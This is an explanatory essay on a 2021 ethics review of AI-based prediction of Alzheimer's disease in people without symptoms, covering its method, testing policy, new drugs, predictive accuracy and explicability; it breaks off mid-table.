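# Frank Ursin, Cristian Timmermann and Florian Steger on predicting Alzheimer's disease with artificial intelligence

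## The 2021 paper: its question, method and conclusions

Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause of dementia, and it begins to change the brain many years before any memory loss. Machine-learning programs can use these changes and other data to estimate whether a person will develop the disease. In *Ethical Implications of Alzheimer’s Disease Prediction in Asymptomatic Individuals Through Artificial Intelligence* (March 2021), Ursin, Timmermann and Steger asked whether doctors should offer such an estimate to asymptomatic people, who notice no problems with memory or thinking. They concluded that doctors should offer the test only to people who request it and, for now, only within research.

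According to the Alzheimer's Association's *2026 Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures*, the disease gradually damages and destroys nerve cells. Fragments of a protein called beta-amyloid clump together outside the cells, and an abnormal form of another protein, tau, tangles inside them. In people with rare mutations that virtually guarantee the disease, researchers found that amyloid rose up to 22 years before symptoms were expected, and 18.9 years before on average. Doctors can use a brain scan, spinal fluid test or blood test to detect these changes through biomarkers, which are measurable signs of disease. Some people with positive biomarkers have the brain changes for the rest of their lives but never develop dementia.

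A machine-learning program learns which combinations of such signs came before the disease in people whose later diagnosis is known, then looks for the same combinations in someone new. Aljuhani, Ashraf and Edison (2024), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Imaging Dementia*, describe models that combine scans with genetic data or spinal fluid measurements. Another model they describe used only brain scans, from 1,002 patients, and predicted a diagnosis of Alzheimer's 75.8 months ahead on average. It identified every patient who later received the diagnosis and wrongly flagged 18% of the others, but nobody had yet shown that it would do as well in the general patient population. Ursin and colleagues cite the same model as a sign of the technology's progress. They also describe a two-step plan for whole populations, which was being tested at the time. A program first picks out high-risk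 people from socio-demographic or prescription data, and doctors then test those people for biomarkers to find candidates for drug trials.

Frank Ursin, the first author, earned his doctorate in ancient history and worked at Ulm University until 2021. He moved to Hannover that October, according to his Hannover Medical School staff profile, *PD Dr. phil. Frank Ursin*. In October 2025 he completed his habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, there with a thesis on informed consent and explicability in AI diagnostics.

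A German dispute prompted the 2021 paper. In 2018 the German Medical Association advised against offering predictive tests to people with no symptoms and no family history of Alzheimer's. Ursin and colleagues complain that it barely justified this advice, citing only a lack of evidence that the tests are valid and the difficulty of informed consent. A survey of 108 German hospitals, however, had found that doctors were already using biomarkers to assess risk in ordinary practice.

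### The method

Ursin and colleagues adapted a review format that Sofaer and Strech proposed for bioethics in *The Need for Systematic Reviews of Reasons* (2011). In medicine, a systematic review gathers every study on a factual question, such as whether smoking causes cancer, and draws an answer from all of them. Sofaer and Strech argued that reviewers cannot settle an ethical question this way, because the same reasons can support several reasonable conclusions. They proposed that reviewers instead answer the factual question of which reasons authors have given for or against a view. Ursin and colleagues therefore looked for the ethical arguments that authors use for or against offering AI-aided prediction to asymptomatic people.

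They began with a search of PubMed, the main medical database, for papers that mention AI, Alzheimer's and ethics together. It returned 76 records, none of them significant in their judgment. They then ran five broader searches, the last on 19 November 2020:

- two in PubMed on ethics and the diagnosis of Alzheimer's (134 and 173 records)
- one in PubMed for reviews of AI in predicting or diagnosing Alzheimer's (117)
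- one in the Cochrane Library, a collection of medical reviews (34)
- one in PhilPapers, a philosophy database, for the single word "Alzheimer" (430)

The search found 888 records, or 844 without duplicates, of which Ursin, Timmermann and Steger kept 18. They give reasons for 307 exclusions: 39 validity studies of particular tests, 62 studies of late-onset Alzheimer's, 34 studies of non-human subjects, 96 that did not deal with AI and 76 that contained no ethical arguments. They presumably excluded the other 519 based on their titles and abstracts.

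Ursin coded the arguments in the 18 papers, grouped them into themes and sorted them into reasons for and against. Timmermann and Steger reviewed his work until all three agreed. They ended up with ten entries in favour and 21 against. The reasons in favour include the right to know about one's own health and the chance to plan for the future. Those against include the lack of a treatment that slows the disease, doubts about accuracy, the right not to know, and the fear of losing insurance or a job. Another is the difficulty of explaining an AI system's output, which the authors discuss as explicability.

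The two counts are little guide to which side is stronger. Sofaer and Strech warn readers not to mistake the most common reasons for the best ones. The counts also involve a good deal of double counting, since eight of the 18 papers are themselves reviews. Ursin and colleagues cite three sources for the point that knowing one's risk does not alter the disease, and all three are systematic reviews that may well be repeating the same original authors.

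The sorting also involved judgment. Birchley and Ives (2022), in *Fallacious, misleading and unhelpful*, object to calling any such exercise a systematic review, arguing that a reviewer who groups reasons together is already evaluating them. The 2021 tables support their objection. Ursin and colleagues list a demand to restrict for-profit testing among the reasons *for* offering prediction. They list calls for better physician training and common guidelines among the reasons against, although these look more like conditions for offering it well.

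### Four principles

Ursin and colleagues weigh the arguments under the four principles of Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, a standard framework in medical ethics, because a list of reasons does not by itself yield a recommendation. Ko and Cho (2026) define the principles in plain terms in *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in dementia research*.

Respect for autonomy protects a person's right to make decisions without controlling interference. Ursin and colleagues conclude that a predictive test respects autonomy when the person has asked for it and can assess the result, because nobody is then imposing the information on them. Consent must be voluntary, and the person must be competent, have adequate information and understand it.

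Beneficence requires positive action to benefit others. On this principle, a doctor should carry out an early test only if it benefits the patient. Ursin, Timmermann and Steger name two benefits, planning for the future and ruling out other causes of cognitive impairment, but the second doesn't help someone who has no impairment. They also say that AI may improve precision and reduce human error, and so deserves exploration.

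Non-maleficence is the duty not to do harm. Ursin, Timmermann and Steger conclude that whether the harm of telling people their results outweighs the benefit depends on the setting in which the test is offered (the use case). Counselling may reduce the harm, so they hold that it has to be part of the procedure.

Justice concerns the fair distribution of care, benefits and risks. Ursin and colleagues argue that governments need to know how many people will require care, so citizens who want universal health coverage must do their share, which may include consenting to randomised government testing. This is in tension with a rule of testing only on request, and they say only that autonomy, the right not to know and the avoidance of harm "must be weighed with societal needs".

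Ursin, Timmermann and Steger discuss explicability mainly under autonomy and non-maleficence, not as a separate principle. In a 2022 article listed in Hannover Medical School's *Publications* (2026), they ask whether medicine needs explicability as a fifth principle. Some concerns about data governance and the environment fit the four principles less easily, as Ko and Cho found when they mapped 18 reviews of AI in dementia onto them.

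### Use cases and conclusions

Because so much depends on the setting, Ursin and colleagues tabulate nine use cases with the verdicts they found in the literature:

| Setting | Verdict in the literature |
|---|---|
| Research in general | Research rules, ethics committees and informed consent protect participants |
| Research: people with symptoms who seek help | Benefits outweigh harms |
| Research: consenting volunteers without symptoms | Harms outweigh benefits, so disclosure should be restrictive |
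| Screening everyone | Turns everyone into patients or "patients-in-waiting" |
| Screening people with known risk factors | Misses some patients and still creates "patients-in-waiting" |
| Psychological screening before the test | Misses some potential patients |
| Voluntary access for everyone | Disclosure on request is justified |
| Voluntary access: people with symptoms who seek help | Benefits outweigh harms |
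| Voluntary access: people without symptoms who seek help | Disclosure is unjustified |

Disclosure here means telling people their own results.

The authors state their main recommendation more fully in the conclusion than in the abstract, and the fuller version is the better basis for judging their position. They write in the abstract that pre-symptomatic testing "should only be offered on request", and in the conclusion that doctors should offer it only "upon request in a research use case". The two statements are compatible, since the conclusion adds a second necessary condition. But someone who read only the abstract could reasonably suppose that a memory clinic may test any healthy person who asks, which the conclusion rules out.

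The table fits the conclusion less well. Its last line agrees with the conclusion, citing a 2020 article by Ivanoiu, Engelborghs and Hanseeuw for the view that a memory clinic should not disclose biomarker results to asymptomatic patients. But two lines higher, Ursin and colleagues cite the same article for the opposite view, that disclosure on request is justified when access is voluntary and open to everyone. One could treat the first as a rule and the second as an exception, but the exception would then cover most of the cases the rule applies to, because most of the people whom open screening would reach have no symptoms. The contradiction probably arose because Ursin and colleagues pooled settings from different publications, none of which covered them all.

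The third line is a bigger problem for the conclusion. Ursin and colleagues want to confine testing of asymptomatic people to research, yet they record that the harms outweigh the benefits for those people in that setting. The two positions are compatible if testing is separated from disclosure, since a research team can scan a volunteer without telling the volunteer the result. The source for the third line, a 2018 paper by Erdmann and Langanke, supports restricting disclosure, and Ursin and colleagues also cite it for a participant's right to full disclosure on request. This gives a coherent policy in which researchers test volunteers who consent, withhold the results by default, and tell those who ask. They probably mean this, though they never set it out in one place.

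The phrase "offered on request" is odd, since a person who has never heard of a test cannot request it. Ursin and colleagues partly address this problem. They hold that doctors should not use the right not to know as a reason to hide the existence of such tests. In their view, a doctor may mention that prediction is possible and should then wait to be asked.

Ursin, Timmermann and Steger also find it "questionable at present" whether population-wide screening with machine learning is ethically appropriate. They recommend training physicians to communicate AI-aided predictions, and they consider explainable AI ethically necessary for future clinical use. They write that patients have to be told when AI produced a prediction, although earlier in the paper they describe that question as unsettled. They explicitly tie their main recommendation to the circumstances of 2021, when no drug slowed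 the disease. Two drugs now do, and both are approved only for people who already have symptoms.

### How far the method supports the conclusions

Judging by their titles, only four of the 18 papers concern AI or predictive modelling. The other 14 deal with biomarkers, early diagnosis, consent and the changing definition of Alzheimer's. The authors excluded 96 records for not dealing with AI, but they cannot have applied that criterion to every record, or most of the final 18 would have been excluded too. So few of the papers concern AI because the one search that combined AI with ethics had found nothing useful, and the later searches covered either ethics or AI, but not both.

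Ursin and colleagues draw unevenly even on the four AI papers. Two are technical surveys of deep learning, which they cite in the tables only on accuracy. The third, a 2020 review by Graham and colleagues, is their only source for the demand that AI diagnoses be transparent and for the entry on data governance, algorithmic bias and accountability. The fourth is a 2020 review of the ethics of predictive modelling by Angehrn, Sostar and colleagues, who reported that authors had "covered scarcely" the issues specific to predictive models. One of those issues, the possibility that health systems would limit access to future treatments according to predicted risk, has no entry of its own in the 2021 tables.

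The main recommendation is still fairly well supported despite this. Distress, discrimination and the absence of a treatment are reasons for caution about any early forecast of Alzheimer's, whether a radiologist or an algorithm makes it. The review therefore supports a rule about prediction in general. The further claim that AI adds new problems has much less support in the reviewed literature and depends largely on what Ursin and colleagues bring in from the wider ethics of medical AI.

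Arguments about biomarkers can also overlook how AI differs. People have to turn up for a scan or a spinal tap, which gives them a chance to refuse, but a program can sort them by their prescriptions without a visit. In the two-step plan described above, a rule of testing only on request governs the second step, but the first step produces a risk estimate before anyone can make a request.

It is harder to understand why Ursin and colleagues excluded late-onset Alzheimer's, and they give no reason. Early-onset disease, which begins before age 65, makes up about 6% of cases according to the overview *Understanding the genetics and neurology*, and forms caused by a single gene about 1%. Nearly everyone who might receive a prediction would therefore be at risk of the late-onset form. In practice the criterion did not limit the paper to early-onset disease, since none of the 18 titles is confined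 to that form.

The paper's comparison with other illnesses may be skewed. Ursin and colleagues take guidance from the rules for predictive testing in Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, because ethicists had already used those rules as a model for genetic tests in early-onset Alzheimer's. The rules require voluntary consent, counselling, confidentiality and a delay where there is evidence that the result would cause psychosocial harm. These safeguards are easy to apply to an AI forecast, but evidence about how badly people take the news is harder to apply, because someone with one of the early-onset mutations is almost certain to fall ill, whereas an asymptomatic person with a positive biomarker may never do so.

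The criterion may also have excluded relevant papers. *Before it is too late* (Schicktanz, Schweda and colleagues, 2014) is specifically about pre-symptomatic prediction of late-onset Alzheimer's, but it is neither among the 18 papers nor in the reference list. Most of its concerns, including distress, suicide, stigma and insurance, appear in the 2021 tables from other sources. One concern missing from the tables bears directly on the recommendation to keep testing within research. A trial of a drug that targets a biomarker may ethically enrol only people who have that biomarker, so volunteers would have to agree beforehand to learn their status, and researchers could not withhold results until someone asked for them.

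## Who should be offered a prediction

Ursin and colleagues' 2021 recommendation to test people who ask falls between two other positions. Some authorities would not test people without symptoms outside research, because the tests predict too little and the results don't lead to treatment. Some commentators would test widely, so that families and health systems can plan. Because Ursin and colleagues also confine testing to research for now, their practical advice is closer to the authorities' position than their argument from autonomy suggests.

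### No testing outside research

The German Medical Association, or Bundesärztekammer, in its *Stellungnahme zum Umgang mit prädiktiven Tests* (2018), advised doctors about people with no measurable impairment. It was responding partly to companies that advertised tests online. Its advice depends on the person's family history and complaints:

- **No symptoms and no family history:** it advises against predictive tests.
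- **A parent or sibling with early-onset disease:** if an inherited mutation is likely, a test for the three known genes makes sense after counselling.
- **A family history of late-onset disease:** it advises against predictive tests. A variant of the APOE gene, ε4, raises the risk but predicts too little, and no preventive measure exists.
- **Memory complaints that tests do not confirm:** it advises against predictive gene tests. Doctors should first look for other causes, such as depression.

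Ursin and colleagues criticize the Bundesärztekammer for giving thin reasons. This is fair criticism of the first recommendation, where the Bundesärztekammer mentions only a shortage of valid studies, but not of the whole document. The Bundesärztekammer also explains that an amyloid scan cannot reliably show when symptoms will begin, that no treatment would follow from a positive result, and that false results can do harm. It adds that many people, and some doctors, do not know how little such tests can predict.

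The Bundesärztekammer is more lenient than Ursin and colleagues in one respect. It calls a blanket refusal to test paternalistic and wants doctors to counsel people who still want a test, without requiring them to join a study.

Rummer and Danner (2026) make a stronger case for the strict view in *Früherkennung einer Alzheimer-Demenz*, a preliminary report for IQWiG, the German institute that assesses the benefits of medical care. They ask whether people need a test to get the benefits they expect from early detection. A person can exercise more, write an advance directive or give a relative power of attorney without knowing their amyloid status. The harms, such as overdiagnosis, come only from testing. The phase before symptoms lasts about 2 to 15 years, so some people who test positive will die of something else before symptoms appear, after years of needless worry.

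Rummer and Danner also compare the evidence with five World Health Organization conditions for screening. The evidence clearly satisfies only one, that the disease is serious. It is still unclear, for example, whether the tests predict well enough and whether early treatment works. A separate IQWiG project is assessing the medical benefit. Rummer and Danner conclude that early detection in people without symptoms is ethically indefensible if that project finds no benefit.

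Their argument does not fully support that conclusion. People can write an advance directive at any time, but some may do so only after learning that they are likely to develop dementia (although Rummer and Danner cite critics who doubt that people change their lifestyle after such news). Knowing one's own risk is also a benefit that only a test can provide, and people they interviewed valued it. The lack of a medical benefit is a good reason for a health service not to run a screening programme, but a weaker reason to refuse someone who understands this and still wants to know.

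Clinical guidelines in 2026 mostly follow the strict view. According to Rummer and Danner, the German dementia guideline advises against using short cognitive tests to screen people without complaints, and blood biomarkers are not recommended for them either. The *Alzheimer's Association Clinical Practice Guideline on the use of blood-based biomarkers* (2025) covers only people with measurable impairment. Dementia Researcher lists a guideline on prevention for 2027. *Dementia risk estimation in persons at risk and the predictive turn* (Gerards, Baumeister and colleagues, 2025) describes expert criteria that class amyloid scans as inappropriate for people without symptoms. The criteria for spinal fluid tests make an exception for people at increased risk of cognitive decline, if the test fits their goals and the doctor has fully discussed the possible results.

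These guidelines do not stop people from getting tested. In Germany anyone can pay privately for a blood test or brain scan, although doctors who offer these risk liability if they fail to inform the patient properly. Someone turned away by a memory clinic may therefore buy the same test with less support than a study would provide.

### Testing on request

Ursin and colleagues defend testing on request on grounds of autonomy, because it fits both a doctor's duty not to impose unwanted information and the duty to provide information that helps patients decide. This argument does not depend on a medical benefit, so the objection that nothing can be done with the result does not refute it. It does depend on the person understanding what they are asking for, which is why counselling is so important to it.

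They use the six safeguards in the Huntington's guidelines for the procedure: voluntary consent, counselling, confidentiality, delay where harm is likely, testing only mature adults, and no discrimination because of the results. These rules are useful for giving someone a forecast, but the precedent is less helpful in deciding whether to offer one. The closest equivalent to the Huntington's test in Alzheimer's is a test for the early-onset genes, whose carriers have a lifetime risk of up to 100% according to the Bundesärztekammer. It estimates the risk for people with one copy of APOE ε4 at 15% to 30% between the ages of 65 and 85, and at up to 40% for people with two copies. People without the variant still have a risk of 6% to 9%. The Bundesärztekammer supports testing for the early-onset genes and advises against using APOE to estimate individual risk, so the near-certainty of the result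 was part of the case for offering the test. An AI forecast for an ordinary asymptomatic person is usually more like the APOE result than the early-onset one.

Some of the safeguards also need adapting. Counselling may have to continue for years, because a forecast, unlike a gene, can change with every new scan. Protection against discrimination is harder to provide, since Ursin and colleagues found no international agreements on biomarker tests comparable to those on genetic privacy. The rule about delay depends on what treatment is available. Waiting does no medical harm while nothing can be done, but it could do serious harm if early treatment worked.

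Counselling is the most obvious gap in practice. Schicktanz, Perry and colleagues (2020), in *Demenzprädiktion als ethische Herausforderung*, describe a German project that invited 80 organisations to debate dementia prediction. Of these, 24 named delegates for a conference in June 2018. In a joint statement, the delegates called for standards for counselling before and after a test, and for an agreement on who may offer one. In the short version, published by Universitätsmedizin Göttingen, they also asked for funded counselling independent of the test provider. Eight years after the conference, Rummer and Danner still found no agreed rules. The lack of rules is probably the best defence of the restriction to research, where an ethics committee can require counselling even without national standards.

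### Testing widely

Ursin and colleagues begin the case for wide testing with the people who may need to adapt if someone is going to develop dementia, including insurers, banks, employers, other road users and marriage partners. Their main argument, however, is that justice may require citizens who want universal healthcare to take part in random government tests. They add that if many people refused, welfare states could not secure enough money and staff for future care. They also hold that a minimum of disclosure is unavoidable, because some results may matter to the people tested.

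If citizens owe the state their participation, their consent is not fully voluntary. Ursin and colleagues do not say what should happen to someone who refuses.

They also do not consider anonymous samples, which would arguably remove the need for any disclosure. A health ministry could measure biomarkers in blood from several thousand people and record only their age and sex. It would learn what share of each age group had abnormal results, but nobody could tell the donors their own results, so there would be no conflict with the right not to know. Governments can also do some planning without predictive tests. Germany has no population-wide dementia screening, yet Rummer and Danner cite projections that the number of people with dementia there could rise from about 1.8 million in 2021 to as many as 3 million in 2070.

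Anonymous samples would show how many people have abnormal biomarkers, but not how many of them will develop dementia. To find that out, researchers would have to link the samples to later medical records, and they would then have to decide again whether to warn anyone. Families making plans and companies recruiting for drug trials also need individual results. These needs are reasons why someone might choose a test, but they do not show that citizens have a duty to the government to take one.

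Prevention, another possible reason for wide testing, does little to justify it. Gerards and colleagues cite an estimate that action on lifestyle-related risk factors could prevent up to 45% of dementia cases, but doctors can advise people on these risk factors without testing them.

Fairness is a better reason to offer testing to people who haven't asked for it. The Bundesärztekammer reports that willingness to take predictive tests rises with education, so testing only on request would probably favour educated people. This matters less while a result doesn't lead to any treatment. If a preventive drug became available, people who did not know to ask for a test could miss out on the drug.

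### What new treatments change

All three positions depend to some extent on the premise that no disease-modifying treatment exists. The amyloid-targeting drugs lecanemab and donanemab have made this untrue for people with early symptoms. Aljuhani and colleagues report that US regulators had approved both by late 2024. The drugs became available in Germany in April and September 2025. The approvals cover mild dementia and mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline that comes before dementia. According to *Efficacy and safety of donanemab in the European eligible population* (2026), the EU approval of donanemab is limited to people with at most one copy of APOE ε4, which excludes those with two copies, who have the highest APOE-related risk.

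How much these drugs help is also disputed. Rummer and Danner report that the committee that decides what German statutory insurance covers found no proof in the manufacturers' data of added benefit over existing care. Newer candidates may do better. Volpe (2026), in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*, describes a mid-stage trial of diranersen, which targets tau. After 96 weeks, participants on the most promising dose had declined 38% less than those who started on a placebo, a difference of 1.09 points on an 18-point scale. The participants in this trial, too, already had early-stage disease.

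As of August 2026, regulators had approved no Alzheimer's drug for people without symptoms, so the premise still holds for the people Ursin and colleagues wrote about. Knowing one's risk may now have a small indirect benefit, because someone with a positive result could watch for the first symptoms and seek treatment quickly. But they could do much the same without a test by seeing a doctor as soon as they noticed a problem.

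The trial most likely to change this is TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3, in which the drug company Lilly is testing whether donanemab reduces the risk of developing symptoms. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)*, participants are 55 to 80 years old, perform normally on a telephone test of thinking, and have a tau result that indicates amyloid in the brain. They receive infusions of donanemab or a placebo without knowing which, for a study that can last up to 332 weeks (over six years). Lilly expects 2,996 participants, apparently including about 800 in a separate 12-month study of a different dosing schedule. The registry record lists completion for November 2027. In September 2026, Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* still described the trial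 as under way.

A positive result would weaken the strict view most, because doctors could no longer object that a test leads to no treatment. They could still object that the benefit was small, or that the drug could cause brain swelling and small bleeds in people who might never develop dementia. Testing on request would gain support, and one of the main reasons for restricting tests to research would no longer hold.

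But a positive result would also make it harder for doctors to justify waiting until a patient asks. Ursin and colleagues write that a doctor's duty to warn may not apply to Alzheimer's, partly because no disease-modifying treatment is available. By the same reasoning, the duty might apply once a preventive drug existed, and their argument would then give more support to actively offering tests. The case for wide testing would also be stronger, though screening would still need an accurate test and an acceptable balance of benefit and harm. The trial would directly support only the kind of tau test used to select its participants. An AI forecast based on other data might help doctors decide whom to test, but the trial would not show that such a forecast was enough to justify starting treatment.

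A negative result would strengthen the strict view, and advocates of wide testing would have to rely mainly on the argument about planning. It would least affect the case for testing on request, which is based on a person's wish to know. But the failure of one amyloid drug would not prove that prevention is impossible, and a drug that targets tau might still work.

A small benefit from the drug would be the most awkward outcome. Regulators might approve it, but insurers might refuse to pay for it after a finding like the German committee's. Doctors would then have to counsel healthy people about a test whose main medical use was to give them access to a drug of doubtful value.

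### Disease or risk

Experts also disagree about whether a person with abnormal biomarkers but no symptoms already has Alzheimer's disease. According to Rummer and Danner, the criteria that an Alzheimer's Association workgroup revised in 2024 allow a diagnosis from biomarkers alone. According to Gerards and colleagues, the International Working Group's 2024 criteria also require typical symptoms, so a person with abnormal biomarkers and normal thinking is only considered at risk.

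The biological definition has a good precedent in cancer, which doctors often diagnose before the patient notices anything. But nobody knows how often people with abnormal Alzheimer's biomarkers go on to develop symptoms. Rummer and Danner report that critics call the wider definition "disease mongering", because it attaches a stigmatising label to healthy people without offering them a treatment. Despite its wider definition, the Alzheimer's Association does not currently support testing asymptomatic people in routine care.

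If a person already has the disease, a test for it is a diagnosis, and doctors usually have stronger reasons to offer a diagnosis than a prediction. The Bundesärztekammer's 2018 statement likewise distinguishes predictive tests from tests that detect an existing disease before symptoms appear. Under the Alzheimer's Association's definition, an amyloid scan of a 60-year-old without symptoms could become a diagnostic test instead of a predictive one, even though what it can predict has not changed.

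Whether people are described as having Alzheimer's disease or as being at risk of it may also affect who gets a preventive drug. The registry entry for TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 lists the participants' condition as Alzheimer's disease and excludes "healthy volunteers", although participants must have normal cognition. If the trial succeeds, regulators could approve donanemab as a treatment for an early stage of the disease or as prevention for people at risk, and insurers may cover the two uses differently. People labelled at risk could still be treated, since doctors already prescribe drugs for risk factors such as high cholesterol.

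The dispute matters less for many AI forecasts. A program that works from prescriptions or socio-demographic data does not measure amyloid or tau, so it cannot establish that someone has the disease under either definition. A doctor would therefore be wrong to tell an asymptomatic person that they have Alzheimer's based on such a forecast.

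## What an AI prediction tells a person, and what consent requires

A person who consents to a prediction needs to know how much the result can tell them. In 2021, Ursin and colleagues described the technology as "already at an advanced stage" and cited the brain-scan model that predicted Alzheimer's 75.8 months ahead. But the patients behind that figure had all gone for a scan because of memory loss, so the figure is weak evidence about people without symptoms.

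### How well the models predict

Ding, Sohn and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Learning Model to Predict a Diagnosis of Alzheimer Disease*, trained a model on PET scans that show how much sugar each part of the brain uses. The 1,921 scans came from 899 participants in a long-running research project, and each was paired with the participant's diagnosis at the last follow-up, which was Alzheimer's, mild cognitive impairment or neither. The researchers then tested the model on 188 other scans from the same project and on scans of 40 patients from their own hospital.

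The 75.8 months and the perfect detection rate both come from the 40 hospital patients. Seven of them had an Alzheimer's diagnosis at the end of follow-up. The model flagged all seven but also six of the other 33, so a positive result was right in 7 of 13 cases. Seven patients are too few to establish a detection rate, and Ding and colleagues report a margin of error that extends down to 65%. In the larger test, the model found 29 of 36 cases, or 81%.

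Specialists who read the same 40 scans found only four of the seven patients with Alzheimer's but wrongly flagged only three others. Four of their seven positive results were therefore correct, about the same proportion as the model's. The model missed fewer patients, but a patient it flagged had no more reason to believe the result than one flagged by the specialists.

The average time from the scan to the last follow-up was 75.8 months, but this is not how much warning the model gave. The average covers all 40 patients, most of whom did not have Alzheimer's at their last follow-up. Those who did may have received the diagnosis well before then.

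ARC, a newer model from Stanford University, is more relevant to the people Ursin and colleagues had in mind. *Brain scans may help spot Alzheimer's risk before memory loss begins* (Afshar, 2026) reports that the researchers trained and evaluated it on scans of 180 "SuperAgers", older people with unusually strong cognitive abilities, and 110 people with Alzheimer's. Everyone in both groups was at least 75. The scans record brain activity at rest, and the model learned which patterns of connection between brain regions distinguish the two groups.

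The researchers then applied ARC to 818 slightly younger, unimpaired adults with 5 to 15 years of follow-up data. People with more Alzheimer's-like patterns declined faster, built up amyloid faster and were more likely to develop the disease. According to Dolan (2026), in *Brain wiring patterns of SuperAgers may help flag Alzheimer's risk*, these people's initial memory scores were similar to everyone else's, so the scans contained information that the memory tests missed.

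The accuracy figure for ARC is easy to misread. Hunterton (2026), in *Some people reach 75 with the memory of a 45-year-old*, writes that the score distinguishes SuperAgers from Alzheimer's patients about 85% of the time. This probably paraphrases the "area under the curve" of 0.85 in the research abstract by Zhao, Xie and colleagues, *Functional Connectome of Superagers Reveals Early Markers of Resilience and Vulnerability*. That figure means that, for a randomly chosen SuperAger and a randomly chosen Alzheimer's patient, there is an 85% chance that the model gives the patient the more Alzheimer's-like score, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison is also fairly easy, because the two groups are at opposite extremes and the patients are already ill.

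A healthy 65-year-old would want to know how often the model is right about people like them. Neither the abstract nor Afshar's article gives that figure, and a difference between groups cannot replace it. As an invented example, suppose 10% of people with the Alzheimer's-like pattern develop the disease within ten years, compared with 5% of everyone else. People with the pattern would have twice the risk, but 90% of them would not develop the disease in that time. For now, ARC looks more useful for choosing participants for prevention trials, which is close to what its lead author, Kanhao Zhao, told Newsweek he hoped for.

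### What a positive result means

Even a good test can be wrong about most of the people it flags if few of the people who take it will develop the disease. For example, doctors give a hypothetical test to 1,000 people without symptoms. The test flags 90% of the people who will develop Alzheimer's (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who will not (its specificity).

| Result | If 100 of the 1,000 will develop the disease | If 30 of the 1,000 will |
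|---|---|---|
| True positives | 90 | 27 |
| False positives | 90 | 97 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 3 |
| True negatives | 810 | 873 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 50% | about 22% |

The last line is the positive predictive value (PPV). If *p* is the share of people who will develop the disease, then:

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

The test is equally good in both columns. When the disease is rarer, there are far fewer true positives and slightly more false positives, which come from the people who will stay well.

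Real tests may do worse. If Ding and colleagues' model matched its hospital results (100% sensitivity and 82% specificity) in a group where 3% of people will develop the disease, only about 15% of its positive results would be correct. Its sensitivity and specificity might be lower in that group, since brain changes are probably harder to detect in people who have no symptoms yet.

Ursin and colleagues want doctors to explain a tool's accuracy, sensitivity and specificity to the patient. The patient needs the positive predictive value (PPV) more, and could easily mistake "90% sensitivity" for a 90% chance of developing the disease. Plain counts avoid this confusion. If 30 in 1,000 people will develop Alzheimer's, a doctor could say: "Out of 1,000 people like you, 124 get a positive result. Of those, about 27 go on to develop Alzheimer's and about 97 do not."

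The doctor should also mention that the risk before the test was 3 in 100, because someone who hears only that a positive result multiplies their risk by seven may well mistake the result for a diagnosis. A negative result needs the same care because it adds only a little reassurance. 97 in 100 people would have stayed well in any case, and 3 of the 876 people who test negative will still develop the disease.

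These counts mean little without a time limit, because "will develop the disease" could mean within five years or at any time before death. Fewer people will develop it within five years, so a positive result is less likely to be correct for that period. A person told they have a 22% risk also doesn't know whether symptoms would begin at 68 or at 88, which matters for the planning that Ursin and colleagues count as a benefit.

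Many models give each person an individual probability, which is more useful than a group average if the model is well calibrated. When a well-calibrated model gives people a 20% risk, about 20% of them develop the disease. A model can rank people well without being well calibrated. Halving every probability, for example, would leave the ranking and the area under the curve unchanged, but a person with a stated risk of 20% would now have one of 10%. Ding and colleagues list calibration among the work still to do before doctors could use their model.

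### Scores and cut-offs

In interview studies that Ursin and colleagues reviewed, people who had learned that a biomarker was "elevated" understood that their risk was higher but uncertain. They wanted to know how a measurement on a scale had become a category. Ursin and colleagues write that AI cannot provide this explanation, because black-box systems, whose workings people cannot follow, only distinguish between "has that condition" and "does not have that condition".

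This is wrong as a general claim, and their own leading example contradicts it. Ding and colleagues' model gives three probabilities, for Alzheimer's, mild cognitive impairment and neither, and Ding and colleagues took the highest as the model's answer. A patient with a 40% probability of Alzheimer's and lower probabilities for the other two would count as a case of Alzheimer's, and so would a patient with 98%. A doctor could tell the patient the probabilities instead. ARC also places people along a spectrum. When a model of this kind gives a yes-or-no answer, somebody has chosen a rule for converting its score into that answer.

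Ursin later took a narrower view. In *Levels of explicability for medical artificial intelligence* (2023), Ursin, Lindner and colleagues treat binary output as a limitation of particular systems, such as one that detects diabetic eye disease. They want doctors to tell patients which outputs a system can give.

Part of the 2021 objection still holds. Whoever sets a cut-off decides how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case, and Ursin and colleagues found no consensus on how much predictive power is enough. A patient can reasonably ask who chose the cut-off and why. The score is also harder to interpret than a biomarker. A high amyloid reading at least shows that there is a lot of amyloid in the brain, whatever that implies for the patient. A deep-learning score of 0.7 doesn't measure a substance, and it corresponds to a 70% risk only if the model is well calibrated.

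### Consent and explanation

Ursin and colleagues link consent to explicability because valid consent requires understanding, and a doctor cannot tell a patient why a black-box model predicts a serious illness. They propose "digital counseling", comparable to genetic counselling, in which patients learn about the AI system behind the prediction. They also suggest showing patients a simplified brain image that highlights the areas most relevant to the result.

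The images may not help much. Ding and colleagues produced maps of this kind and found no distinct sign of the disease that a human could interpret, since the model seemed to use the whole brain. Simplifying and enhancing the images could make the prediction look better understood than it is.

In 2023 Ursin and colleagues described an experiment with a program that reads X-rays of hip fractures. Doctors rated highlighted images at 4.4 out of 10, written explanations at 7.0 and the two together at 8.8. This suggests that a written explanation would be worth adding, but the result may not apply to dementia forecasts, because doctors can't check a forecast by looking at the scan, as they can with a broken hip.

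In their article on a fifth principle (2021, in print 2022), Ursin, Timmermann and Steger considered why explicability matters. They examined seven position papers from radiology associations, all of which raised the issue of opacity in AI systems. The French radiologists were especially strict, saying that a doctor who cannot explain an algorithm's result to the patient must not use it, even as a second opinion.

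Ursin, Timmermann and Steger concluded that medicine does not need explicability as a fifth principle, because it mostly serves to prevent harm and make informed consent possible, which the four existing principles already require. They also think explicability has some value of its own, because patients may want to understand their situation and how doctors assessed it even if no treatment exists. Asymptomatic people who ask for an Alzheimer's forecast are in this position.

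If explicability is mainly a means to other ends, patients will not always need the same amount of it. The 2023 paper divides it into four levels, shown here with examples for an Alzheimer's forecast:

| Level | Question it answers | What a doctor might explain |
|---|---|---|
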